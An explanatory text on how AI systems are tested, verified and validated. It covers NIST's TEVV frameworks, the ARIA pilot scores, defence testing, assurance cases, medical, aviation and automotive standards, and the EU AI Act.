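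The framework also suggests that, ideally, different people should handle verification and validation than handle test and evaluation. This fits poorly with the 2025 map, in which verification and validation are kinds of evaluation. The advice makes more sense if "test and evaluation" means producing measurements and "verification and validation" means judging whether they are good enough, because a tester who also makes that judgment may be tempted to move the pass mark.

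Independence is easier to arrange for verification. An outside laboratory needs the specification, the system and some test data that the developer hasn't seen. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that offers part of this service. It scores models on datasets it keeps secret so that developers can't train on them, as MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. A good score on these tasks is independent evidence of what a model can do, but a fire service would still need to test the model in its own control room.

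Validation can't be independent in the same way, because the people who understand the intended use usually have a stake in it. A ward nurse knows more than any outside laboratory about how alerts disturb a night shift, but may dislike the new system for other reasons. A sensible compromise is for outsiders to design the study and analyse the results while the nurses do their normal work. In a similar arrangement, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for US federal agencies, agreed in March 2026 to work with NIST on "hands-on testing within real federal workflows", according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

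Separation also has drawbacks. Testers who stay away from the developers until the system is finished will find mistakes when they are most expensive to fix. A firm with two programmers can't hire a third to check their work, but they can check each other's. This removes some of their shared blind spots, though both remain under the same commercial pressure.

### TEVV-Athlon

In August 2026 NIST published a draft method for planning such checks, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. It is meant to cover everything from statistical models to AI agents, so it contains no standard set of tests. An organisation uses it to build its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure.

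Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages. For the law firm that handles wills and is considering a spam filter, they might go like this:

1. **Articulate and organize.** The partners want staff to spend less time on junk mail, and they don't want to lose a single letter from a client. They bring in the receptionist, who reads the mail, and the technician who would run the filter.
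2. **Define and construct.** They decide to count how many genuine emails the filter catches and how long staff take to rescue them. They plan a run on old mail, then a month's trial in the office.
3. **Apply and measure.** On 4,000 genuine emails from last year, the filter catches two. In the trial, staff check a daily list of caught mail.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** An error rate of 0.05% sounds excellent. But both caught emails were from people who had unexpectedly inherited money and wanted a lawyer, which is exactly the business the firm wants.

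The partners would probably keep the daily list and prevent the filter from deleting anything. That decision depends on knowledge of the firm as well as the error rate, so a supplier without that knowledge could not have made it.

The order of the stages is the most useful part of the method. NIST makes organisations state their aims before choosing what to measure, whereas many start with a test they already know how to run and then look for a reason why the result matters. NIST also warns in its draft about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Marks, a consultant who has spent much of his career assessing technology risk, expects organisations to turn the framework itself into a checklist. He would rather managers asked what an evaluation was meant to find out and what it left untested than whether the system "passed TEVV".

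But flexibility also allows an organisation to be careless. If the law firm had aimed only to reduce junk mail, it could have followed all four stages and still approved a filter that deletes clients' letters. The method relies on somebody choosing the right aims. Two firms that follow it may also get results that nobody can compare.

### ARIA

Another NIST programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), tests applications at three levels. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes model testing, which confirms claimed capabilities; red teaming, which stresses the application; and field testing, which examines how people use it. Model testing is close to verification, since testers compare the application with its maker's claims. Field testing is closer to validation. Red teaming in the pilot was mainly verification, because the red teamers tried to break rules that NIST had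 written beforehand.

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues ran the pilot with seven applications from five organisations. Each application attempted one or more of three tasks:

- **TV Spoilers:** discuss a television series without giving away the plot.
- **Meal Planner:** suggest food that suits the user's diet and preferences.
- **Pathfinder:** give travel advice that is factually correct.

The rules, called guardrails, covered both what an application revealed and what it refused to share, so it could not pass by refusing to answer. An application broke the TV guardrail if it revealed a plot twist or refused to share harmless information, such as the actors' other series.

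For model testing, NIST used fixed prompts, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for somebody with coeliac disease. Red teamers and field testers wrote their own. Field testers then filled in a questionnaire, and trained annotators read the conversations and judged them separately. NIST combined all this into a risk score from 0 to 10, on which a higher score is worse. The report on the pilot, NIST (2025), gives three examples:

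| | Pathfinder application | TV application | Meal application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In all three examples the overall score equals the worst of the three levels. NIST warns against comparing the columns, which belong to different applications doing different tasks. The worst level is different in each column. An evaluator who ran only the fixed prompts would have thought the Pathfinder application almost risk-free, and one who watched only ordinary users would have missed the meal application's bad results on the prompts.

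On the questionnaire, field testers gave the TV application a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, the best possible, but a 5, the middle of the scale, for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. Annotators rated the guardrail worse, at 3.26, in the same field tests. They may have been counting harmless information that the application held back, which users wouldn't necessarily notice, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

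When asked whether a guardrail had been broken, the annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times (15% of those answers). Even with a written rule, they didn't always reach a clear verdict, and neither did the language models that judged answers against OpenAI's Model Spec.

These scores illustrate the method more than they measure the quality of the applications. The list of fixed prompts is very short, with three for television, eight for meals and five for travel. NIST gives no margins of error, though it plans to add them and to consider weighting the ratings. The scores also depend heavily on how they are combined. The meal application would have scored 4.16 if NIST had averaged the three levels instead of taking the worst.

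The tasks were also stand-ins for more serious risks. Red teamers learned that spoilers represented private, proprietary or dangerous information. It is doubtful whether an application that withholds a plot twist would also withhold a patient's diagnosis, and every proxy has this weakness. Like the participants in the medical advice trial by Bean and colleagues, field testers worked from imagined situations, in this case planning a meal or a trip. People with a real nut allergy who intended to eat the food would probably have asked different questions.

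GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA is not a certification programme. A supplier therefore can't use participation as proof that its product is safe.

### How US defence divides the work

Armed forces separated these checks long before anyone applied them to AI. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specifications, usually in controlled conditions and often with the contractor's help. In operational testing, typical military users try the system in conditions as close as possible to combat. US law limits the role of a contractor's employees in operational tests of major weapons, so it requires the most independence from the contractor in the tests that involve users.

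The division roughly matches verification and validation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds safety to both, so that verification checks the system against safety specifications and validation checks that it does its job without unacceptable risk. The match isn't exact. Soldiers who try a drone in a dust storm may discover that its camera never met the specification, and engineers running a developmental test may realise that nobody could read the screen in sunlight.

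The Pentagon's main rules on testing software are in two instructions, and *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined how well they cover AI. Under DoDI 5000.87, the software acquisition rules, each programme writes a test strategy. It sets out how testers will check individual features against developmental criteria, and how they will show that the software is effective and suitable in operation and can survive a cyberattack. DoDI 5000.89, the general policy on test and evaluation, encourages automated data collection and reusable test scripts. Neither gives the detail that an AI system needs. Supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides specific measures for AI and advice on describing the conditions in which it will operate. The study rated the coverage of AI testing as "explicit", but only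 when that guidance is included. A programme office that read only the two instructions could write a test strategy that looked complete but contained little about AI.

In 2023 a National Academies committee recommended that the US Air Force appoint a senior official to lead its testing of AI-enabled systems. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut about half the staff of the Pentagon's independent office for overseeing operational testing, on the grounds that some of its work was redundant. The armed services still run the tests, but fewer outsiders are now available to question the results.

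The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has also found too little early involvement by testers, too little repeated testing and too little continuing feedback from users, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Releases Draft Guide on COTS Testing & Evaluation*. The first two faults make validation come late or only once. In September 2026 the GAO issued a draft guide for agencies that buy commercial products, with a five-step process for operational testing before the purchase. The guide covers complex hardware and the software inside it. It excludes software sold on its own, so it would apply to a camera with a built-in AI model but not to a chatbot.

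### Assurance cases

By the end of a TEVV process, an organisation may have proofs, test scores, trial results and interview notes, produced by different people at different times. An assurance case combines them into a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its writers start with a claim about that use and break it down into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can directly support each one.

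Suppose a hospital wants to claim that sepsis alerts will get patients on its wards treated sooner. The argument might rest on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The software sends an alert within a minute whenever a patient's score passes the threshold | Tests with simulated patient records | Verification |
| At that threshold, the model catches 60% of sepsis cases on these wards | Silent running on live data | Verification against a target, in the place of use |
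| Nurses act on half of the alerts for patients with sepsis | Trial on two wards | Validation |
| In 20% of those cases, doctors had not already started treatment | Review of patients' notes during the trial | Validation |

The claims depend on each other. If the hospital treats 200 patients with sepsis a year, the alerts would lead to earlier treatment for about

200 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 12 patients

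A much better model that caught 80% of cases would raise this to 16. Keeping the original model but getting nurses to act on 90% of the alerts would raise it to almost 22. A hospital that looked only at the model's accuracy would spend its money on the smaller improvement. The calculation also shows how much the argument depends on the trial. If nurses ignored every alert, the result would be zero, however thoroughly the supplier had verified the software.

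The case is still incomplete because it leaves out harm. Each alert takes a nurse away from somebody else, so the hospital needs another claim about false alarms, with its own evidence. It also needs a claim that all of these claims will still hold next year. A written argument is useful largely because readers can spot such omissions more easily in it than in a folder of test reports.

An assurance case resembles the requirements formula but is usually weaker. A trial on two wards, for example, supports the claim about nurses but doesn't prove it. Its writers should therefore say how strong each piece of evidence is and what would change their minds.

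The main objection to assurance cases is that people write them to get a system approved, so they collect only favourable evidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In the preceding years, BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years. He also found that the company hired as independent adviser had failed to check the work properly. The safety case had gaps that a careful reader could have found, but nobody responsible for checking it found them. Appointing an independent checker does little good unless that person has the time, the expertise and a reason to object.

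### Should there be one TEVV standard?

NIST invited comments on its 2025 outline, and several industry bodies thought it tried to cover too much with one set of terms. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. The forum represents companies that develop such models, which face problems that makers of narrower systems, such as spam filters, do not. Hugging Face (2025), whose website hosts over 2 million AI models, objected that evaluation "is not limited to TEVV" and listed benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact among the alternatives. The US Chamber of Commerce was more welcoming. In a letter signed by Richards, it offered to help with the work and asked for changes that would support innovation and competitiveness.

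Hugging Face's objection is largely about what "TEVV" means. NIST treats benchmarking as testing and studies of real-world impact as evaluation, so both fall under TEVV. Some researchers use the term much more narrowly. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) describes TEVV as one tradition among several, with roots in formal software verification and a focus on guaranteeing a minimum or average level of performance. That tradition was one of the least common approaches in recent AI research, partly because it requires an understanding of the system that researchers often lack for general-purpose models. Hugging Face would be right to complain if a standard used the term in this narrow sense. NIST can avoid most of the confusion by keeping its wide definition and stating it clearly.

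The forum's request is more substantial, and NIST has partly met it. The planned standard is a general framework that will not prescribe particular methods, which leaves room for separate guidance. Slides for an advisory committee (NIST, 2026) show that by March 2026 NIST had drafted guidelines on automated evaluations and listed other documents on statistics and on monitoring systems after release. One stated aim was to develop guidelines for the companies building the most advanced models.

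Common definitions are useful even without common tests. A buyer who receives a supplier's "validation report" could look up what "validation" should mean and ask whose needs the supplier had in mind. But if a standard prescribes no methods, the buyer can't use it to judge whether the supplier's evidence is any good, and suppliers may still advertise that they follow it.

Neither of NIST's TEVV documents is final. The proposed standard was still only an outline when NIST updated its page on 30 July 2026. The project's first full draft, a companion document on AI documentation, had come out that month, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). Once written, the TEVV text will go to an American industry committee and then perhaps to the international standards bodies, where NIST will have no more say than any other contributor. The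 TEVV-Athlon draft is further along, with comments due by 6 October 2026. NIST is also revising the AI Risk Management Framework, which could change how the framework divides tasks between the stages.

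## How medicine, aviation and road transport apply the distinction

NIST's frameworks are voluntary and let organisations choose their own tests. Makers of medical devices, aircraft and cars have less freedom, because their products can kill people and regulators can keep unsafe ones off the market. Each field had its own way of separating verification from validation before it began using learned components, and has had to adapt it for them.

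### Medicine splits validation in two

A step-counting wristband contains an accelerometer, which senses movement, and an algorithm that converts its readings into a step count. Researchers running a drug trial might use that count to judge whether patients are improving. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, proposed a three-part scheme for deciding whether such a product is fit for purpose. They split validation in two because engineers traditionally confirm that a product measures what it claims to measure, while doctors also need to know whether the measurement is useful for a particular group of patients.

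| Step | Question | Who answers it | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Does the sensor record movement accurately? | The manufacturer | Engineers place it on a shaking bench with a known acceleration |
| Analytical validation | Does the algorithm turn the readings into the right number of steps? | Whoever developed the algorithm | Volunteers walk while an observer counts their steps |
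| Clinical validation | Does the number reflect the patients' health? | The clinical team that wants to use it | Patients wear it in daily life, and researchers compare the counts with the course of their disease |

Often only the manufacturer can verify the sensor, because it doesn't give outsiders the raw readings. But clinicians have to say how accurate the sensor needs to be, because an error in heart rate that makes no difference to a healthy athlete could hide an irregular heartbeat in a high-risk patient.

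Despite its name, analytical validation is close to what other engineers call verification. Researchers compare the algorithm's output with a reference, ideally after deciding how closely the two must agree. The result holds only for people like the volunteers tested. Goldsack and colleagues note that a step counter developed on healthy college athletes is unlikely to be accurate for someone with a gait disorder. Commercial manufacturers may test only a small group of healthy people in a laboratory, so a company running a drug trial typically has to repeat the validation on its own patients.

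The choice of reference also matters, because errors can accumulate when each new wristband is tested against the previous model. If each model counts 5% more steps than the one before, the third new model will count about 16% more than the original.

A product can pass all three steps and still be useless if patients can't work it or won't wear it. Goldsack and colleagues exclude usability from V3, as well as clinical utility, which is whether using the product improves health or provides useful information about care. V3 therefore covers less than validation in the sense of fitness for intended use. A buyer who hears that a wristband is "clinically validated" knows that its measurement relates to a medical condition, but still needs to ask what happened when clinics used it.

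### An eye-screening device

The scheme also works for devices other than wearables. IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that Thailand's programme screens for. In 2018 it became the first AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the images. Clinic staff photograph both eyes. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are clear enough, and another reports whether it has found more than a mild case of the disease.

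For verification, engineers could photograph a test pattern and check the sharpness and colours of the image. For analytical validation, they would test whether the algorithm recognises disease in good photographs. In a laboratory study, an almost identical system had a sensitivity of 97%.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) provides the important evidence for clinical validation, although it does not use V3's terms. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Existing staff operated the device after four hours of training. Professional photographers separately took wider images and scans of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded them to provide the reference.

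| Measure | Target set beforehand | Result | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The laboratory study and the trial tested the algorithm differently, so the drop in sensitivity from 97% to 87.2% doesn't mean that the algorithm got worse. In the laboratory study, experts graded the same pictures that the algorithm received. The trial's reference images covered more than twice as much of the retina and could reveal swelling that an ordinary photograph doesn't show. Clinic staff also took poorer pictures than professionals do.

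The reading centre's results show how much a test can depend on its oracle. Scans revealed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants, but graders working only from photographs had recognised it in just 6 of them. The device flagged 16 of the 19, though it may have been reacting to other signs of disease.

The researchers discussed the targets with the FDA before the trial, which made it harder for anyone to move the pass mark afterwards. Even so, the sensitivity result is less secure than it sounds. The interval extends below 85%, and 40 participants had no complete reference grading. If the device had been wrong about every one of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. (Some of the researchers also worked for IDx, the device's maker.)

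The device has a narrow intended use and was not designed to detect glaucoma. It flagged only five of the eleven participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, but missing the other six did not violate its specification. However, a patient who takes a clear result to mean that their eyes are healthy could be badly misled, so the device's fitness for use depends partly on what the clinic tells patients.

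Changing the equipment can mean running a new study. The device's maker later paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study that followed in 2023, with patients at eight practices. Other makers use a similar study design. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three such studies of a rival device, with more than 1,200 patients in total, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

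### What the FDA expects of AI devices

In the United States, the manufacturer must provide the evidence and the FDA judges it. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is non-binding draft guidance on what to submit. The FDA had not finalised it by October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finalising it a priority for fiscal year 2027.

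According to the regulatory affairs organisation RAPS, the FDA recommends that manufacturers use the word "validation" only for confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements for its intended use. Under this recommendation, a developer who has tuned a model on what programmers call a validation set would use a different term for that work.

The FDA also recommends that the labelling describe the validation study, including its sites, sample size, reference standard and preset criteria. It recommends reporting results with confidence intervals and breaking them down by characteristics such as age, sex and severity of disease. A clinic whose patients are mostly over 80 can then see whether the study included many people like them.

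The draft covers some of what V3 leaves out. Manufacturers should explain how the device fits into clinical work, assess the risk that users will misunderstand it, and explain how to keep input data compatible. In the FDA's example, a field called "sex" may hold sex at birth in the hospital's records but self-reported sex in the manufacturer's data. The software would accept the hospital's records without an error message, even though one of its domain assumptions was false.

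Both V3 and the FDA draft depend on what the manufacturer claims. Goldsack and colleagues point out that US regulators evaluate the claims made for a product, not everything it can do. A wearable that records heart rate in a drug trial may not count as a medical device, but the same product does if its maker sells it to diagnose atrial fibrillation. This makes the regulator's job manageable, but a clinic that uses a product for a purpose the manufacturer didn't claim can't rely on the regulator's decision.

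Learned models make each step of V3 harder to interpret. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, cite a system for diagnosing hip fractures that relied mainly on facts about the patients and the hospital's procedures, and very little on the X-ray. Such a system could score well on records from the hospital where it was trained. V3's separate steps help only if researchers test the system at a site with different procedures.

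Generative models are even harder to evaluate because users can type almost anything. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that suggests evaluating them in two stages, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the first stage would be a benchmark of medical knowledge, safety and communication. The second, "clinical confirmation", could range from tests on past patient data to a randomised trial. This second stage will have to provide most of the evidence that a model is fit for use, because chatbots' scores poorly predicted what people achieved with them in the medical advice trial. The FDA's paper is not guidance and doesn't commit the agency to this approach.

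### Aviation and learning assurance

Before a new aircraft enters service, the company must show the aviation authority, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe, that the aircraft meets the safety requirements. For a failure that would probably destroy a large aircraft, the usual limit is one in a billion flight hours. By the calculation for failure-free trials, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

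Tests alone therefore can't provide the evidence. For ordinary software, engineers rely largely on a disciplined development process. Under the DO-178C standard, they write detailed requirements, trace them to the code and test the code against them, with more checks where a failure would be more dangerous. They assume that careful people who follow this process will find nearly all the mistakes.

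A learned component weakens that assumption. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aviation, rail and car industries, highlight two reasons. The learning process involves chance, and the component's behaviour comes mainly from data instead of written instructions. They also distinguish three kinds of error that arise in learning. For a camera system that finds the runway, these would be:

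- **Approximation error:** no setting of the parameters would let this type of model recognise runways perfectly.
- **Estimation error:** the training images are only a sample, so a model that suits them may not suit other runways.
- **Optimisation error:** training stops at parameters that aren't the best available, even for those images.

A programmer could check every line of the code that runs the model without finding any of these errors.

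EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which adds planned checks on the data and the training. The agency set it out in a concept paper, and the second issue appeared in 2024. For the runway camera, the work might go like this:

1. Engineers write the requirements and define the operating conditions, such as daylight, at least 5 km of visibility and certain widths of runway.
2. They derive requirements for the data from those conditions, collect images and check that these are accurate, complete and representative. They keep the training and test images separate.
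3. They choose and train a model, and record how they did it.
4. They verify the trained model on the test images, including how it copes with small disturbances.
5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They verify the converted model and then check the complete system against its requirements.

The usual V-model becomes a W because engineers check the AI model once after training and again after installing it. They need the second check because converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer can change its output. Suppose the system reports a runway when the model's score is above 0.5, and the aircraft's computer rounds scores to two decimal places. A score of 0.503 becomes 0.50, so the system no longer reports the runway.

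The data check in step 2 may be the most valuable addition. An engineer who compares the runway pictures with the list of operating conditions can find a gap before training starts, as with the images of rainy nights. The tests in step 4 could miss it, because the test images will probably have the same gap.

Most of these steps are verification. Checking that the images represent real runways is validation, because it tests a domain assumption. Asking whether the operating conditions match the flights airlines want to make is also validation. Learning assurance can't ensure that pilots stay within those conditions. At Warsaw, the crew landed with a tailwind above the limit, and a pilot might similarly use the runway camera in haze. Designers therefore need a way to detect when the aircraft is outside the conditions they tested.

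It is also still difficult to show through testing that a model's error rate is low enough. If the model makes no mistakes on 100,000 independent test images, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 33,000 images. This is far from showing a rate of one failure per billion flight hours, even though a single wrong image need not cause an accident. For now, a learned component in a dangerous role needs something else to limit its mistakes, such as a pilot or a separate conventional system. EASA's 2024 paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

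The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been writing a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, on developing and certifying aircraft products that contain machine learning. EUROCAE's working group dates from 2019 and has included some contributors to the white paper by Delseny and colleagues. The standard was still a draft at the start of 2025, so a company planning to use it should check whether the two bodies have published it and whether its aviation authority accepts it. Without an accepted standard, the company has to agree with the authority on what evidence will be enough.

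### Road transport and hazards without a fault

The long-standing car safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. But a driver-assistance system can be dangerous even when every part works as its designers intended. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these hazards, including those that result from foreseeable misuse. Engineers call the subject SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality".

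A manufacturer that follows the standard usually does so to support its own safety claims. In Europe, it also needs an authority's approval before selling a type of car, while in the United States the manufacturer itself certifies that its cars meet the federal safety standards.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
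| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known** | Engineers confirm that the system behaves safely | Engineers reduce the risk and verify the result |
| **Unknown** | No action needed | Engineers look for such scenarios, and validate that the remaining risk is low enough |

One example is a car that brakes automatically when its camera system detects a pedestrian. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 18 metres to stop, if the system takes 0.3 seconds to react and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second every second. The system normally detects a pedestrian at 40 metres. On a rainy day, somebody crosses the road behind a large open umbrella, and the system detects them only at 12 metres. The car brakes as designed but hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h.

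The camera took a clear picture, the computer ran the model correctly and the brakes worked, so nothing malfunctioned. In the standard's terms, the umbrella is a triggering condition that exposed an insufficiency in the system. Engineers who think of umbrellas in advance can add images of people carrying them to the training data, or fit a radar. They can then verify the change on a test track by sending dummies with umbrellas across the road and checking that the car detects every one at 18 metres or more.

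Validation has to deal with scenarios that nobody thought of. If the manufacturer decides that it can accept one dangerous miss per million kilometres, then by the calculation for failure-free trials it would need to drive about 3 million kilometres without a dangerous miss. A hundred cars each driving 300 km a day would cover that distance in 100 days.

As in other failure-free trials, the result depends on the test conditions. If 5% of the distance is in rain, the trial shows only that misses in rain are rarer than about 1 in 50,000 km. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers should set and justify such targets, but they decide what rate is acceptable.

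Suppose that after 2 million kilometres the car fails to detect a man bending down to tie his shoelace. The scenario is now known, so the engineers can reproduce it on the track and verify a fix. But the fix changes the system, so the kilometre count should normally restart. Validation in this scheme is used both to find hazards and to estimate the remaining risk, and finding a hazard partly undermines the estimate.

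This sense of validation is narrower than fitness for use, because it concerns only safety. The manufacturer could validate the braking system and still find that drivers dislike it and switch it off.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Engineers use it alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, analyse its errors and build an assurance argument.

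For the braking system, "detect pedestrians at 18 metres or more" would lead to further requirements for the model and its images. The images might need to include umbrellas of different sizes, seen from several directions. If the model still missed people, the engineers might trace the problem to labellers who had skipped anybody whose head was hidden. Adding thousands more images with the same labelling mistake wouldn't help, so the engineers should examine the data as well as the test results.

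### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many industries. Its strictest duties for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts. Aircraft and cars mostly stay under their own sectors' rules, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules.

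Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Some ask only whether the provider has done what the law lists, while others depend on the system's "intended purpose":

| Duty | What someone compares | Depends on the intended purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging | The files and functions with the Act's requirements | Only slightly |
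| Run a quality management system | The provider's procedures with the Act's list | Only slightly |
| Manage risks | The system with its intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Yes |
| Use relevant and representative data | The data with the people and setting the system is for | Yes |
| Test against measures and thresholds set beforehand | The results with the thresholds, and the thresholds with the purpose | Partly |
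| Let people oversee the system effectively | The controls with the risks in use | Yes |

The testing duty combines both checks, since choosing a suitable threshold is part of validation and meeting it is verification.

Under the Act, the provider defines the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The definition is taken from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The duties in the lower rows therefore resemble validation, but they compare the system with a purpose that the provider wrote. A provider could make them easier to satisfy by describing a very narrow purpose. The inclusion of sales material limits this, since a company can't write "for office jobs in Germany" in the manual and advertise the program for every job in Europe.

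Organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls deployers, must follow the instructions and monitor how the system works. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. These duties matter because only the deployer can see how the system works in its own offices.

#### Do harmonised standards show fitness for use?

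For most of the listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses conformity itself. It can rely on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The bodies were late with the AI standards, which was one reason for postponing the duties.

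The presumption helps providers learn what evidence will be enough and lets buyers expect a common minimum of testing and documentation. A standard could also require trials with typical users, so conformity might include some validation.

But the provider would choose the conditions of the trial. Suppose a recruitment program conforms to every relevant standard for office jobs, and the provider tested it with applicants in Germany. A Portuguese employer who uses it to fill warehouse jobs gets little assurance from either the conformity or the test. Even a German employer with office jobs may attract unusual applicants. No standards committee could set one accuracy threshold that suits every employer.

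A system that conforms to the rules can also fall short when used for its intended purpose. Petersen and colleagues argue that a medical system can win approval without being as safe or as fair as it could be. Rules may lag behind what researchers know, lack technical precision or reflect lobbying, and the people who check compliance may not be rigorous. Petersen and colleagues wrote this before the AI Act became law, but the same problems could affect the Act's standards.

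An employer could check the program against its own needs. If the program cuts 500 applications to ten, recruiters can interview 50 randomly chosen applicants from those rejected. If they would have hired none of the 50, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of those rejected were suitable. The program could still have rejected nearly 30 good candidates, but the interviews provide evidence about this employer's applicants, which no certificate does.

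### What the fields share and where they differ

All these schemes put most of the burden of proof on the maker, and all require someone to write down the conditions of use before judging the evidence. The newer guidance also covers the data used to train a model. But "validation" means different things across the schemes. In V3 it includes testing an algorithm against a reference, and in ISO 21448 it means showing that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. Aviation engineers often use it to mean checking the requirements. A supplier that moves from one industry to another therefore can't assume that its old validation report contains the evidence a new customer needs.

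The fields differ most in how much failure they tolerate, and this determines which evidence is practical. The FDA authorised IDx-DR even though it missed about 13% of cases in its trial. The alternative was worse for many patients. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye specialists using a common examination method detected between 33% and 73% of cases. Researchers can measure an error rate of 13% with a few hundred patients.

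Airlines can accept far fewer dangerous failures than medicine can, and nobody can directly measure a failure rate of one in a billion. Aviation engineers therefore rely on evidence about how they built the system, and on other components that catch its mistakes. Car makers fall between medicine and aviation. They can drive test cars far enough to measure fairly rare failures, but fatal crashes are so rare per kilometre that car makers also need simulations, track tests and an argument that connects all the evidence.

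## Systems with no fixed use, and systems that change

Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have to write down the conditions of use before anyone judges their evidence. Developers of general-purpose models release them for many uses they haven't listed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, recommends one model for "your hardest projects" and the other for "everyday work". Neither phrase identifies a task, a group of users or a setting.

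Some people might conclude that nobody can validate a general-purpose model, because validation compares a system with its intended use and the model has no particular one. In that case, only the products built on it could pass or fail, since only they have a definite use.

The argument looks strong when one tries to design the study, because researchers would have to decide who uses the model, what cases they bring to it and how much harm is acceptable. If the intended use is "everyday work", any choice would be arbitrary. Researchers who studied office workers shortening their emails would learn very little about how well the model serves a teenager asking how many painkillers are safe.

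A system is fit or unfit for a particular use, so the claim that a model is fit is incomplete until someone names the use. Suppose a housing association builds a repairs assistant on a general-purpose model. Tenants describe a problem, and the assistant gives them advice and tells staff how urgent the repair is. The association can validate the assistant for that use, but it would be testing the model together with its own instructions, appointment calendar and staff. A good result would therefore apply to the assistant and not to the model alone.

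### Validating for a family of common uses

A developer could reply that it knows roughly what its customers do and can test for that. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models on several kinds of professional work. One internal test draws on projects in consulting, finance and design. Another test consists of legal assignments, and any submission with an invented citation scores zero on the test's main measure. There is also a version of Astra for lawyers.

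The difficulty is that uses within a family can need very different standards. In a test of finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI. On each of the other questions it was right at most four times out of five. Its accuracy on a single attempt therefore lies somewhere between 62.5% and

0.625 + 0.375 × 0.8 = 92.5%

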